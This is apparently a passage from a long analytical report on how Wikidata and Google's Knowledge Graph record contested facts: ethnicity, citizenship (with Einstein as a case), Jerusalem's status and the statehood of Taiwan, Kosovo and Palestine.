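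Relying on scholars treats ethnicity as something outsiders can establish from ancestry, language or religion. Editors have little choice when the person died centuries ago and left no statement. But scholars may be applying a category that nobody used at the time, and they may disagree. They have argued for generations over whether Copernicus was German or Polish, so under a strict reading his field should stay empty. For fictional characters the author decides, though a film adaptation may later change the character's background. The description gives no rule for cases where a person's claim conflicts with the scholarship.

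The aliases for P172, alternative names that help editors find the property by searching, blur the concept further. They include "race", "culture", "tribal affiliation" and "(cultural) nationality", which are different things. People often assign race to others by their appearance, whereas a tribe may keep a legal roll of its members, and a migrant can adopt a culture. The saved statement doesn't show which of these the editor meant. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata's content, likewise found race and ethnicity hard to separate from culture.

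Other knowledge bases have also copied the definition. Nearly the same description appears under *ethnic group (P172)* in CityGraph, a knowledge base at New York University Abu Dhabi, and under *ethnic group (P622)* in the MaRDI portal, from a German project on mathematical research data. Both descriptions include the reference to a "consensus" on the standard of proof, although the consensus was among Wikidata's editors.

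### The unstated majority

People tend to mention what strikes them as unusual. Kraft and Usbeck (2022) call this reporting bias in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, and give the example that people rarely write that a banana is yellow. Similarly, a newspaper profile is more likely to mention that a German politician has Turkish parents than that another has German ones. If editors then copy ethnicity from such profiles, they will mostly fill in the field for minorities and leave it empty for the majority.

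The high standard of proof protects people from careless labelling, but it probably makes this worse because it is harder to meet for the majority. Interviewers ask members of minorities about their background, so those people have often stated their ethnicity in a way that an editor can cite. Few ethnic Germans in Germany have ever had a reason to do so.

The effect is easiest to see in sexual orientation. In Kronk's 2026 audit, only 15,240 people had a stated orientation, and 75.5% of those were not heterosexual. That is clearly not the true share, so Kronk repeated the analysis with every unstated person counted as heterosexual. Kronk found no way to do the same for ethnicity, probably because the default varies by country, such as Japanese in Japan and Han in China.

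Kronk downloaded data on 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026. Of these, 78,065 (1.20%) had an ethnicity statement and 2,489,203 (38.26%) had a citizenship statement. The most common values in the two fields look very different:

| Ethnic group | Share of those stated | Country of citizenship | Share of those stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 22.4% | United States | 9.54% |
| Han Chinese | 18.2% | Germany | 6.53% |
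| Ashkenazi Jewish | 14.1% | Japan | 6.46% |
| Euro-American | 12.8% | France | 5.77% |

If editors labelled everyone at the same rate, Germans, Japanese and French people would rank near the top on the left as well. None of them does, which fits the theory. But Han Chinese and Euro-Americans do appear there, even though Han Chinese make up more than 90% of China's population and Euro-Americans are the majority in the United States, so majorities don't always go unlabelled. Official biographies in China routinely give a person's ethnic group even when it is Han, which may explain why Han Chinese appear. American sources also discuss race more openly than German or French ones.

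Even within the United States, Wikidata editors label ethnicity unevenly. The ethnicity field has 1.75 people labelled African American for every one labelled Euro-American, although white Americans outnumber Black Americans in the population by more than four to one. Relative to population, editors have labelled Black Americans at least seven times as often as white Americans. The true gap may be smaller, because some white Americans could have narrower labels such as "Irish American".

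In an earlier count summarised by Kraft and Usbeck, Radstok and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. The most common label was Greek among historical people (more than 400) and African American among modern people (roughly 100).

Majority ethnic groups do appear when the item describes a country instead of a person. In *Esquilo*, the blogger rtnf found that Japan's item uses P172 to list Japanese people alongside Koreans, Chinese people and Ainu people.

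### What the 2026 audit can support

Kronk also tested whether the gaps in the data were random, using three standard statistical categories. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the people concerned, as when a damaged disk loses every hundredth record. Despite the name, values are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded facts. For example, obscure people may have fewer fields filled in, which a statistician can correct for by comparing equally well-known people. Values are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing value itself, and no such correction works.

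Kronk ruled out the first possibility for all seven properties tested, including gender, birthplace and occupation. Kronk then ran regressions on a random sample of 200,000 people to test whether empty fields could be predicted from the number of Wikipedia articles about each person, their gender, whether they were born after 1900 and similar facts. Citizenship appeared to be missing at random, while ethnicity and sexual orientation appeared to be missing not at random.

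That describes the unstated majority in statistical terms. It is weaker support than it looks, because a regression cannot compare people by a value that nobody recorded for them. Kronk acknowledges this limit. The comparison between African Americans and Euro-Americans is better evidence, since it uses an outside figure for the size of each group.

The snapshot may also not represent Wikidata as a whole. It has fewer people than the 8.32 million gender statements that Baker and Mahal counted by 2024. An earlier query in UMBC's teaching slides, *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, returned 10,298,074 humans, though it may have counted some twice. Kronk does not explain the difference. Every person in the snapshot had an English label, so the download may have left out people without one. That would favour people whom English-speaking editors had described.

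The share of women supports the same conclusion. It was 28.71% of those with a stated gender, while Odell and colleagues reported about 18% for May 2022 and Metilli and Paolini's count from April 2022 gives about 24%. Editors could hardly have made up the difference that fast across millions of entries.

Some of the audit's other figures need checking:

- It reports 5,178,210 citizenship statements, or 2.08 for each person who has any. Few people have two citizenships. A query that asks for several fields at once returns a row for every combination, so someone with one citizenship and three occupations takes up three rows. If Kronk counted rows, people with long entries weigh more in the percentages.
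- Western Europe and North America have 53% of the citizenship statements and 14% of the world's population. Dividing one by the other gives 3.8, but the audit says that these nationalities are over-represented 5.50 times.
- Women are 12.6% of ethnic Bengalis and 12.6% of people who speak or write Bengali. They are 14.8% of Arabs and also 14.8% of people who use Arabic. Far more people have a language statement than an ethnicity statement, so two exact matches are unlikely unless one table drew on the other.

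The broad findings hold despite these problems. Wikidata rarely records ethnicity by any plausible count, and its citizenship data is heavily skewed towards Europe and North America. The exact ratios are not reliable enough to reuse, and neither are comparisons between small ethnic groups, such as the finding that Afro-Germans have the highest share of women, at 42.1%.

### Race among scientists and engineers

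The first study of race and citizenship in Wikidata had already run into the unstated majority without naming it. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, took the 50 most frequent values of P172 and sorted them by hand into races, starting from the US government's categories. They did this because, as they saw it, Wikidata records ethnicity but not race. These are their percentages for the four largest groups:

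| | World population | All with a listed ethnicity | Scientists | Software developers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17.80 | 37.63 | 83.95 | 44.08 | 70.74 |
| Black | 14.83 | 18.60 | 9.05 | 16.95 | 14.72 |
| Asian | 31.14 | 39.35 | 1.10 | 20.34 | 5.97 |
| Middle Eastern | 24.57 | 2.37 | 5.46 | 15.25 | 6.75 |

Shaik and colleagues concluded that Wikidata over-represents white people and under-represents every other race. But in their own table, the overall shares of Black and Asian people are higher than in the world population. The shortfall for Middle Eastern people depends on a baseline of 24.57%, which is doubtful because the same paper puts the Middle East at 5.55% of the world population in its citizenship analysis.

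The figures also cover only people with an ethnicity statement. Of the people with a recorded citizenship, 57.10% were European and 16.47% North American, so it is hard to see how only 38% could be white unless editors had mostly left white people's ethnicity blank. *Filling in the Blanks?* repeats the result without this restriction, giving white people as 37% of all humans in Wikidata, though the real share is probably much higher.

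Some of the groups were tiny, and the percentages for software developers all match a sample of 59 people, 26 of them white and 10 Black. The citizenship table gives Africa 11.90% of the world's population but 0.00% of every group in Wikidata, presumably because Shaik and colleagues counted only the 50 most frequent countries. They also compared people from all of history with today's population, a limitation they acknowledge.

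Their remedy was to add people to Wikidata. They used software to match the names in a catalogue of 112 Black scientists to Wikidata items, which worked for 93.75% of them, and then began registering a "MinorityBot" to import such lists. Adding entries for missing scientists would fill a real gap. Whether a bot should also fill in the ethnic group property (P172) is more doubtful, because a catalogue's label doesn't show that the person claims that ethnicity or that scholars widely agree on it.

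### Citizens of countries that no longer exist

Wikidata's *country of citizenship (P27)* records a country that recognises the person as its citizen. This is a legal test with a clear answer for most living people. But the property's aliases include "nationality", "nation" and "country", so editors who search for those words also find P27. Another alias is "(legal) nationality", while *ethnic group (P172)* has the alias "(cultural) nationality". One game for quickly adding statements to Wikidata asked players for a person's "nationality" and saved the answers as P27. Its maker changed the wording after a player complained that the concept was murky.

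Wikidata defines country of citizenship legally, so the property cannot record a person's sense of belonging. Notes on its constraints state that neither the Basque Country nor Tibet is a country. Someone who feels primarily Basque will therefore appear under Spain or France, and of the two fields, only ethnic group (P172) could record their Basque identity. FactGrid, a database for historians, makes the distinction more explicit. It limits *Country of citizenship (P616)* to citizenship "in the legal sense" and directs users to a property it calls freer for ethnic or regional identity.

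Most of the notes on P27 deal with history. As Ferranti et al. (2025) explain in a paper on Wikidata's constraints, a constraint can forbid particular items as a country of citizenship. The accompanying note tells the editor what to enter instead:

| Value | Advice to editors |
|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Use Cisleithania (the Austrian half) or the Kingdom of Hungary, which had separate citizenships |
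| Yugoslavia | Use one of five successive states between 1918 and 2003 |
| Ancient Greece | Use a smaller state such as Athens or Sparta |
| Hong Kong | Use China for people born after 1 July 1997 and British Hong Kong for those born before |
| Regions in Pokémon | Leave them out, because it is unclear whether they are countries |

Much of this is careful work, and the advice on Austria-Hungary corrects a mistake that many readers would make. But the advice is inconsistent about whether renaming a country creates a new citizenship. A woman who lived in Belgrade from 1925 to 2000 would need five citizenships even if she never moved, partly because the Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes was renamed Yugoslavia in 1929. For Hungary and Austria, according to the notes, a change in the country's official name does not create a new citizenship. A query that counts people's citizenships would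 therefore make it look as if Yugoslavs moved between countries unusually often.

The Hong Kong rule uses date and place of birth as a substitute for legal citizenship. British Hong Kong was a territory with no citizenship of its own, and a child born there to Japanese parents would normally have been a Japanese citizen. (The English note also omits people born on 1 July 1997, whom the Chinese version includes.) The same problem arises wherever an editor or bot copies the country of birth into P27, because many states pass citizenship from parent to child with little regard for place of birth.

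People who use the data often simplify it again. *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021) tested whether question-answering systems do worse on people from some countries, and merged old states into modern ones to get usable groups. Prussia and East Germany became Germany, and the Kingdom of Hawaii became the United States, so a Hawaiian who died before the American annexation of 1898 counts as American. The paper also merged the Republic of German-Austria, the Austrian state of 1918–19, into Germany. Merging is hard to avoid when some groups are very small, and it may not have affected the results much, but each merger involves a historical judgment.

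*Framing War Across Languages* (2026), which compares how Wikipedia's language editions describe battles, uses P27 for a purpose further from its definition: inferring the national alignment of commanders and politicians. Where citizenship is missing or not enough, it uses their affiliations and memberships. Citizenship is a sensible first guess, but it fails for rebels and exiles. Subhas Chandra Bose, for example, was legally a British subject while leading the Indian National Army against Britain.

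### Albert Einstein's citizenships

Einstein's life includes most of these difficulties. The record in literarybibliography.eu's *Albert Einstein*, which appears to reuse Wikidata's values, lists seven entries under "country of citizenship" with no dates. Google Arts & Culture's *Albert Einstein German, Swiss and American?*, an exhibition by Barbara Wolff of the Albert Einstein Archives, makes it possible to check them:

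| Value listed | What happened |
|---|---|
| German Empire | Citizen by birth in 1879, released in January 1896 |
| statelessness | From 1896 until he became Swiss |
| Switzerland | From February 1901 until his death in 1955 |
| Cisleithania | Never a citizen |
| Weimar Republic | Citizen, but the starting date is disputed |
| Germany | Overlaps with the German Empire and the Weimar Republic |
| United States | From 1940 |

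The Austrian entry uses "Cisleithania", which is more precise than "Austria-Hungary", as the constraint note asks, but it is factually wrong. A professorship in Prague in 1911 required him to become an Austrian citizen, and he swore the oath of office, but he left for Zurich in 1912 before the naturalisation was complete.

The value "statelessness" is accurate, but it doesn't fit the property's definition because it is not a country. Editors could instead enter "no value" with the dates 1896 and 1901. That would keep the field consistent, but anyone looking for stateless people would have to search for the absence of a country.

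His second German citizenship is the hardest part. When he joined the Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin in 1914, he insisted on remaining Swiss, and for years German officials treated him as a foreigner who had to renew his residence permit. Then he won the Nobel Prize while travelling in Japan, and Germany and Switzerland both wanted to represent him at the ceremony. The Academy declared him a citizen of the Reich, and the German ambassador attended.

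Officials found a legal argument for Einstein's citizenship afterwards. He had taken an oath as a member of the Academy in 1920, which made him a state official, and only citizens could be state officials. He disputed this for months, but on 7 February 1924 he wrote that he raised "no objection to this interpretation". His German citizenship therefore began in 1914, 1920 or 1924, depending on whose reasoning one accepts, and ended in 1934, when the Nazi government revoked it.

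Wikidata could record most of Einstein's citizenship history in dated statements, including three for his disputed German citizenship, each with its own starting date and source. A plain list of the seven values omits the dates and sources, so readers cannot tell that he was Swiss for 54 years and stateless for five, or that he was never Austrian.

GPTKB, a knowledge base built from the output of a language model, loses different details. Its entry for Albert Einstein lists the German Empire and the Weimar Republic as separate citizenships but links both names to the item for modern Germany. GPTKB records four options considered for the Empire, which included Nazi Germany, West Germany and the Kingdom of Württemberg but not the German Empire itself.

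### For and against recording ethnicity

Citizenship is at least a matter of public law, but ethnicity is more personal, and it is reasonable to ask whether a public database should record it at all.

The main argument for recording people's ethnicity is that volunteer groups such as AfroCROWD, which works on coverage of Black history and culture, need to know who is missing before they can correct gaps. Readers may also want to find Sámi composers or Aboriginal judges, and many people are proud of their background and have said so publicly. *Ethical Considerations of Including Gender Information in Open Knowledge Platforms* says that demographic information can "enhance, highlight, and celebrate diversity". Leaving everyone's ethnicity blank also isn't neutral if readers assume that an unlabelled scientist is white.

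The same article warns that others could use such data for surveillance and targeting. A single query would return roughly 11,000 people labelled as Ashkenazi Jews, based on Kronk's percentages, and some of them are presumably alive. Officials in the German-occupied Netherlands used population registers set up for other purposes to find Jews. Opponents can object to the list even if they accept that every label in Wikidata is accurate. Wikidata's policy on living people calls for special consideration of their dignity, but deleting a statement does not remove it from copies already made.

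Another objection, which also applies to the dead, is that the field is falsely precise. It reduces mixed ancestry, or an identity that changed over a lifetime, to one or more fixed names. The editor who chooses them may not belong to the group. The archivist Rachel Winston, whom the article quotes, argues that word choice often reveals when an outsider has described an ethnic community.

The strong case for finding gaps justifies much less labelling than it first appears to. P172 can't measure the representation of ethnic groups while majorities go unlabelled, and adding more minority labels would not help. As with gender, a random sample would measure representation better, and researchers would not have to publish the answers as statements about individuals. Even Kronk, who calls ethnicity critically under-documented, does not recommend a campaign to fill it in. The audit's priorities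 are more biographies from Africa and Asia, better data on rural birthplaces, and descriptions in languages such as Hindi and Swahili.

For lists of named people, the current standard of proof seems about right for anyone who has publicly claimed an ethnicity. It is less convincing for living people who have not, because agreement among scholars does not replace their consent. Editors elsewhere are stricter. Wikipedia's WikiProject Ethnic groups calls ethnicity "a minefield" and states that it does not intend to identify all individuals by ethnic group. Metabase, a knowledge base about the Wikimedia movement's activities, allows only a few properties on people, to minimize the personal data it stores. One of these properties links to the person's Wikidata item, which may still record their ethnicity.

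## Jerusalem in Google's Knowledge Graph

Wikidata can record Einstein's citizenships with dates and sources, but a website that copies only the values loses both. The best-known example of this loss concerns Jerusalem. In November 2015, a Google search for the city usually showed a panel of facts beside the results, titled "Jerusalem" and subtitled "Capital of Israel", with no qualification.

The panel drew on the Knowledge Graph, a knowledge base that Google launched in 2012 so that its search engine could give answers as well as links. The researchers Heather Ford and Mark Graham tried to trace the phrase to its origin. With a translator's help, they compared how the Arabic, Hebrew and English Wikipedias described the city, then examined Wikidata, Google and Freebase, another knowledge base with content from volunteers. Graham's *Semantic Cities* (2016) summarises their resulting book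 chapter, and Ford and Graham's journal article *Provenance, power and place* (2016) develops the argument.

### Two claims to one city

After the war of 1948, Israel held western Jerusalem and Jordan held the east, including the Old City. Israel captured the east in 1967, and in 1980 its parliament passed a basic law that made the whole city Israel's capital. Defenders of the phrase "Capital of Israel" say that every country chooses its own capital, and that Israel's parliament and government have long worked in Jerusalem.

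Palestinians see East Jerusalem as the capital of their state and Israel's rule there as an occupation. To them, a caption that assigns the whole city to Israel presents the annexation as settled. The UN Security Council declared the 1980 law "null and void", as Xinhua's *Colombia opens embassy in Jerusalem* (2026) recounts, and held that the law did not change East Jerusalem's status as occupied territory.

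The word "capital" can mean the city that a country's law names, the city where its government works, or the city that other countries recognise. In France, Paris is all three. The Dutch constitution names Amsterdam, but the government sits in The Hague. In 2015, Israel's law named Jerusalem as the capital and its government worked there, but other countries did not recognise it as the capital.

### From an article to a field

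According to Ford and Graham, the claim passed from Wikipedia into structured data and then into Google's panel. Part of this route is inferred, because Google had named Freebase, Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook among its sources but refused to answer questions about how it produced particular results. In Slate's *Why Does Google Say Jerusalem Is the Capital of Israel?* (2015), Graham considered whether someone at Google had chosen the wording to make a political point or the databases had produced it automatically. He thought the second far more likely, because Google handles too many searches to adjust many results by hand.

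The starting point was an English Wikipedia article that, in May 2016, spent almost 1,500 words on Jerusalem's contested status, according to a Washington Post article that NDTV republished. A field called "capital" has no room for the history or the legal arguments, so they were lost.

The schema does not explain why only one claim survived. In Wikidata, the items for Israel and Palestine can each have Jerusalem as their capital, and qualifiers can name the parties that dispute each statement. Graham wrote in Slate that "multiple truths" are hard to fold into a single database entry. That is fair for a field that takes one value, but Wikidata's fields can take several. The two claims also cover different areas, which is a harder problem. To record the Palestinian claim precisely, an editor needs a separate item for East Jerusalem, and a program that reads only the item for Jerusalem may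 miss the claim.

Moving to one database also meant merging communities that had settled on different wordings in their own Wikipedia editions. In early summer 2021, as Graham and Dittus report in *Geographies of Digital Exclusion* (2022), the first paragraph of English Wikipedia's article on Jerusalem explained that Israel and the Palestinian Authority both claimed the city, and that neither claim had wide international recognition. The Arabic article opened by describing it as "the largest city in occupied Palestine", and the first sentence of the Hebrew article described it as the capital of the State of Israel. In Wikidata, all these editors share one item for the city.

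*Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure*, a later article on the same problem, gives the example of Tibet. English Wikipedia distinguishes the geographic region from the political unit, the Tibet Autonomous Region, but other language editions make this distinction differently. A bot that copies from all of them can change a statement's meaning while keeping its wording the same.

Still, separate articles do not always show readers a dispute more clearly. In 2021, the first sentence of the Hebrew article made the same unqualified claim as Google's panel had in 2015, but a reader of the article could read the rest, check its references or look up who had written the sentence.

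### What the copying left behind

Copying also separated claims from their sources. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) points out that every statement in Wikidata should have at least one reference. In 2016, Ford and Graham reported that half of Wikidata's statements had none. Another 30% cited only "Wikipedia", without saying which article, which left about a fifth with a more specific reference.

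The difference matters most for a disputed claim. Here are two references that an editor or bot might attach to the same statement:

```
Statement      Israel, capital, Jerusalem

Reference 1    imported from: English Wikipedia
Reference 2    stated in: Basic Law: Jerusalem, Capital of Israel (1980)
```

A reader learns almost nothing from the first, and the article may have changed since the bot copied it. The second shows that the claim rests on Israeli law, so a reader who thinks recognition matters more can see that it is missing.

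Bots had done most of the copying, and Wikidata's licence gave little reason to keep the sources. Facts are generally not subject to copyright, and Wikidata's founders released its data under terms that let anyone reuse it without credit. Wikipedia's licence does require credit. Denny Vrandečić, who led the Wikidata project, had written that there should be no wholesale extraction from Wikipedia, but it happened on a large scale anyway.

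Sourcing has improved since then. *Reference Statistics in Wikidata Topical Subsets*, which compared data from 2016 and 2021, reported that about 68% of statements had at least one reference. The newest overall figure, from *RQSS*, a scoring system for Wikidata's references, is more than 73%. The *RQSS* paper was published in 2024 but describes Wikidata as it neared its tenth anniversary in 2022.

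The right comparison for the 73% is the half that had any reference in 2016, not the fifth that had a specific one. The 73% may include many references like the first one above. *SQuIREL* (2026), a newer method for measuring how well Wikidata describes things, excludes references that give only another Wikimedia project as the source, because these do not meet Wikidata's policy. The other references are also of mixed quality. *RQSS* gave the references in its samples an average score of 0.58 out of 1, with weak results for verifiability and objectivity.

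### What the panel left out

Ford's blog post *Semantic Cities* (2015) describes a Google panel that cited UNData, a United Nations database, for Jerusalem's area and population but gave no such citation for the line about the capital. If the Knowledge Graph recorded a source for that line, the panel did not show it. Even the area and population depend on whether East Jerusalem is counted.

Less political facts had the same problem. In August 2016, the panel for Oxford, England, gave a population with no source. Clicking the number enlarged it and brought up a link to a Wikipedia article, which gave a different, more recent figure. Ford and Graham guessed that Google was using an old copy of the article, but readers had no way to check.

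The Washington Post found a similar case in Hillary Clinton's height, which a panel had listed as 5 feet 7 inches. The figure apparently came from an unsourced 2007 Wikipedia edit. Wikipedia's editors had since debated and deleted it, but the panel did not update automatically.

None of this is inherent in structured data. When Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed a web of linked data in 2001, they expected programs to supply evidence on request. If an online service gave a surprising address for someone, the user's computer would request the evidence for it. Wikidata's format allows for much of this. The Jerusalem panel left the evidence out, so the display is probably more to blame than the schema. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google received both claims and chose one, or received only one.

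Ford also says that personalised results prevent people from seeing how their answers differ from other people's. Graham found the same phrase in the Jerusalem panel in searches from Britain, the United States, Israel and the Palestinian territories, so Google Maps is a better example of this effect. Graham and Dittus describe how it shows disputed borders, such as those of Kashmir and Crimea, differently in different countries, usually to comply with local laws. People in each country then see a map they are more likely to accept, and may never learn that other versions exist.

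### Losing the ability to check

Ford and Graham argue that the loss of ability here is more basic than the loss of information. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who judges development programmes by what they enable people to do. A school building, for example, is of little use to children who cannot get to it.

On Wikipedia, someone who doubts a sentence about Jerusalem can check the cited source, mark the sentence as needing a citation, rewrite it, or argue with other editors on the discussion page. Wikidata allows most of this, but its data structures are harder to learn, and one decision there can affect hundreds of language editions. On Google's panel in 2016, a user could click "feedback" and report that the word "Jerusalem" was wrong, but received no reply.

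Ford and Graham conclude that such feedback has no real effect on what Google shows, but their evidence for this is thinner. They quote a Google notice that a user's input "won't directly influence the ranking of any single page", which is about the order of search results, not the facts in a panel. Google may have acted on some reports, but Ford and Graham do show that users could not find out whether it had, or see anyone else's objections.

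The argument also depends on how useful Wikipedia's citations are. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found that about 27% of the claims they checked in the body of articles about notable people had no support in the publicly accessible sources the articles cited. This does not undermine Ford and Graham's point, because Walden and colleagues could discover these failures only because the articles named their sources. Ford and Graham do accept that Wikipedia's tools are not open to everyone in practice, since editors have to learn a specialised language to use them.

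The stakes are higher for a place's residents. *An 'informational right to the city'?* uses the same panel to argue that a city consists partly of its digital presence. If so, residents have an interest in how databases describe their city, as they do in its streets. The argument is more convincing for a neighbourhood's name, which residents may know best, than for Jerusalem's status, on which they disagree.

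### Could the panel have done better?

One defence of the panel is that it has to be short. People use it to save a few clicks, and most want the city's population or a map. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company aimed to be useful and that it would never be perfect. Gerard Meijssen, a Wikimedia contributor, made a similar point about volunteer projects when Graham's article came up on a Wikimedia mailing list, writing that "it is easy to find fault" and that good quality takes a lot of work.

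Google could keep the description short without taking a side, though. "Claimed as capital by Israel and Palestine" is only four words longer than "Capital of Israel". A link to the section of the Wikipedia article on the city's status would take even less space.

A second defence is that Google was following Israeli law. Reference works usually accept a country's own choice of capital, so attaching a warning to Israel's can look like a double standard. But Palestinian law also names Jerusalem as a capital, so following national law would produce two captions. To get only one, Google would have to add that control of the city decides the matter, or that Palestine is not a country. Google could adopt either rule, but readers would need to know which one it applied.

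No wording would satisfy everybody. Many Israelis would object that "claimed" makes a working seat of government sound imaginary, and some Palestinians would object to a caption that treats an occupying power's claim as equal to their own. After the Slate article, Graham received a stream of hostile messages, some from people who objected to his saying that the city's status was contested at all. In *The move from a human-readable to a machine-readable web* (Graham, 2015), he replied that he was not arguing for either side, only pointing out that more than one position exists. Ford likewise wrote that the study was not meant to single out Google or Wikidata.

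Even critics of the panel found it hard to summarise the dispute. Slate wrote that "pretty much nobody else" saw Jerusalem as the capital of any state, while Ford noted in a post that month that some governments regarded it as the capital of Palestine. An advantage of an attributed caption is that both sides can agree it reports their claims accurately, even if they dislike seeing them together.

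### Since 2015

The diplomatic facts have changed since the study. In 2015, Ford wrote that Israel was the only country to recognise Jerusalem as its capital, and Slate wrote that the city had no foreign embassies. The United States recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital in December 2017 and moved its embassy there in May 2018. Colombia's embassy opened on 14 October 2026. It was the tenth in the city, according to both Xinhua and The Jerusalem Post's *Colombia becomes 10th country to open embassy in Jerusalem*. Most countries that have relations with Israel still keep their embassies in Tel Aviv or elsewhere.

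"Capital of Israel" therefore has more international support than it did in 2015, but the phrase would look the same to a reader before and after 2017. Countries can also withdraw recognition, as Australia did in 2022 after recognising West Jerusalem as Israel's capital in 2018.

Google Maps has also labelled Jerusalem as Israel's capital, according to *Terminology and Availability*, a report by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh. The same map marked the disputed border between Israel and the West Bank with a dashed line and undisputed borders with solid lines, but it apparently had no similar way to mark a disputed capital.

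Nobody seems to have published a comparable check of Google's panels or AI answers about Jerusalem in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent case concerns an American election. In October 2026, users found that Google's conversational search tool, AI Mode, named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 presidential election. When they asked about 2020, which Joe Biden won, it named no winner and referred them to the Federal Election Commission's official results. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Google blamed a "technology gap" and that the problem appeared to have been fixed.

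AI Mode gave a source but no answer about Trump's claim that the 2020 election was rigged. Courts had repeatedly rejected the claim and the official results show who won, so Google could have given the answer and cited the rulings and results. The Jerusalem panel, which gave an answer without a source, needs a different remedy, because a citation to Israeli law would support the caption but still leave out the Palestinian claim.

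## Taiwan, Kosovo and Palestine: what counts as a country

Google's caption for Jerusalem depended partly on whether Palestine is a country, because only a country can have a national capital. A Wikidata editor would answer that question with a statement such as "Palestine, instance of, sovereign state", which has the same form as the undisputed "Marie Curie, instance of, human". But governments disagree about whether Palestine, Kosovo and Taiwan are states, and about what would settle the matter, so an editor who adds or removes such a statement takes a side in the dispute.

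When other people's programs need a list of countries, they retrieve the members of the knowledge base's country class. The result determines which places get a row in a table of national incomes, a colour on a map or a line in a drop-down menu. It also determines how many countries the programs count. The United Nations has 193 members; adding its two observer states, Palestine and the Holy See, makes 195, and adding Kosovo and Taiwan makes 197.

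### Four tests and three places

There are two main theories of statehood. Under the declarative theory, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. The Conversation's *Is Taiwan a country or not* traces these criteria to the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which adds that a state exists whether or not others recognise it. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state through recognition by other states.

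A designer could turn the first theory into a test of effective control, and the second into a count of recognitions. Two simpler options are to copy the UN's list of members or to accept each place's own declaration. Here is how the three places fare:

| Test | Taiwan | Kosovo | Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Yes | Mostly, but weaker in the Serb-majority north | Limited, under Israeli occupation |
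| Recognition | Formal relations with 12 governments | About 110 of 193 UN members | 157 of 193 UN members |
| UN membership | No | No | No, but an observer state since 2012 |
| Self-declaration | Yes, as the Republic of China | Yes, in 2008 | Yes, in 1988 |

The figure for Taiwan is from October 2026 (Hipolito, 2026, *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize*). Palestine's is from September 2025, when France, Britain and other Western countries recognised it. Kosovo's is from December 2025. Kenya, Sudan, Syria and the Bahamas recognised Kosovo in 2025, and *Politika e Jashtme* (Morina, 2026) reports that no other country had done so since, as of 9 November 2026.

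Of the three, Taiwan has the most control and the least recognition, and Palestine is the reverse. A designer who combines the two tests still has to choose between them, because the result depends on how much each one counts. Recognition doesn't reliably bring control. Al-Monitor's *Palestinian state more distant than ever, a year after recognition* (2026) quotes a West Bank entrepreneur who had welcomed Western recognition of Palestine and found a year later that the situation was "getting worse by the day".

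Each test also gives awkward results elsewhere. Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, so a strict test of control would have removed Kuwait from the list for seven months. UN membership is easy to check, but Switzerland did not join until 2002, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an applicant. Self-declaration would admit Donetsk and Luhansk, which declared independence from Ukraine in 2014, and Catalonia, which did so in 2017. Kyris and Demjaha point out in *What makes a state, a state* that the rest of the world largely ignored these declarations at the time.

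Membership of other organisations doesn't settle the question. Kyris and Demjaha note that Kosovo belongs to the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and FIFA, while Taiwan, with one of the world's leading economies, is outside the World Health Organization. An article for E-International Relations argues that such signs of acceptance can give a place a considerable degree of statehood without full recognition. That may describe the three places better than a yes or no, but "instance of" has no value that expresses a degree of statehood.

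The parties rely on different principles. China's government holds that Taiwan is part of China and that the UN settled the matter in 1971, when General Assembly Resolution 2758 gave China's seat to Beijing. In a 2022 speech quoted by the Prospect Foundation (2024), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the resolution had decided who represents "the whole of China, including Taiwan". Taiwan's government replies that the resolution doesn't mention Taiwan, which the People's Republic has never governed.

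Serbia regards Kosovo as a province that left without its consent. Kosovo's government points to the war of 1998–99 and to the International Court of Justice, which found in 2010 that the declaration of independence did not violate international law. The court did not rule on whether Kosovo had become a state. Israel's government opposes a Palestinian state as a threat to its security, and the United States has argued that one should come only from direct negotiations. Palestinians answer that their right to a state cannot depend on the consent of the country that occupies their territory.

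### The ISO country codes

Most software developers copy a list of countries rather than choose between these tests. The list is usually ISO 3166, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 1974. It gives each place a two-letter code, a three-letter code and a number, which for France are FR, FRA and 250. Postal services, banks and passport readers use the codes, and the two-letter ones supply internet domains such as ".fr".

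According to ISO's *The International Standard for country codes and codes for their subdivisions*, the list covers countries, dependencies and "other areas of particular geopolitical interest", not just sovereign states. Its 249 entries include Greenland and Antarctica. A maintenance agency of 15 organisations manages the codes. Nine are national standards bodies, including those of the United States, Iran and Morocco, and six are international organisations, such as the Universal Postal Union. China, Serbia and Israel have no national body in the group.

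The agency leaves the hardest decisions to the UN. It assigns letters to a new country after the UN reports that the country has joined, and as a general rule it gives no code to a place that is neither a UN member nor the dependency of one. The names come from two UN publications, a bulletin of country names and a list of codes for statistics. The results for the three places are very different:

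| Place | Two-letter code | Name in ISO 3166 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TW | Taiwan, Province of China |
| Palestine | PS | Palestine, State of |
| Kosovo | none | none |

None of the three is a UN member, so the general rule doesn't explain the difference. Much of the difference is historical. ISO acknowledges that its list contains legacy entries that would not meet its current definition of a country, and Taiwan is presumably one of them. Peter Chang, a member of Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, complained in Eye on Taiwan's *Taiwan urged to address mislabeling by ISO as part of China* that the list has used the wording "Province of China" since 1974. ISO changed Palestine's label to "State of" in 2013, soon after the UN General Assembly made it an observer state. Kosovo declared independence decades after the list's first edition, and no UN decision has given ISO a reason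 to add it.

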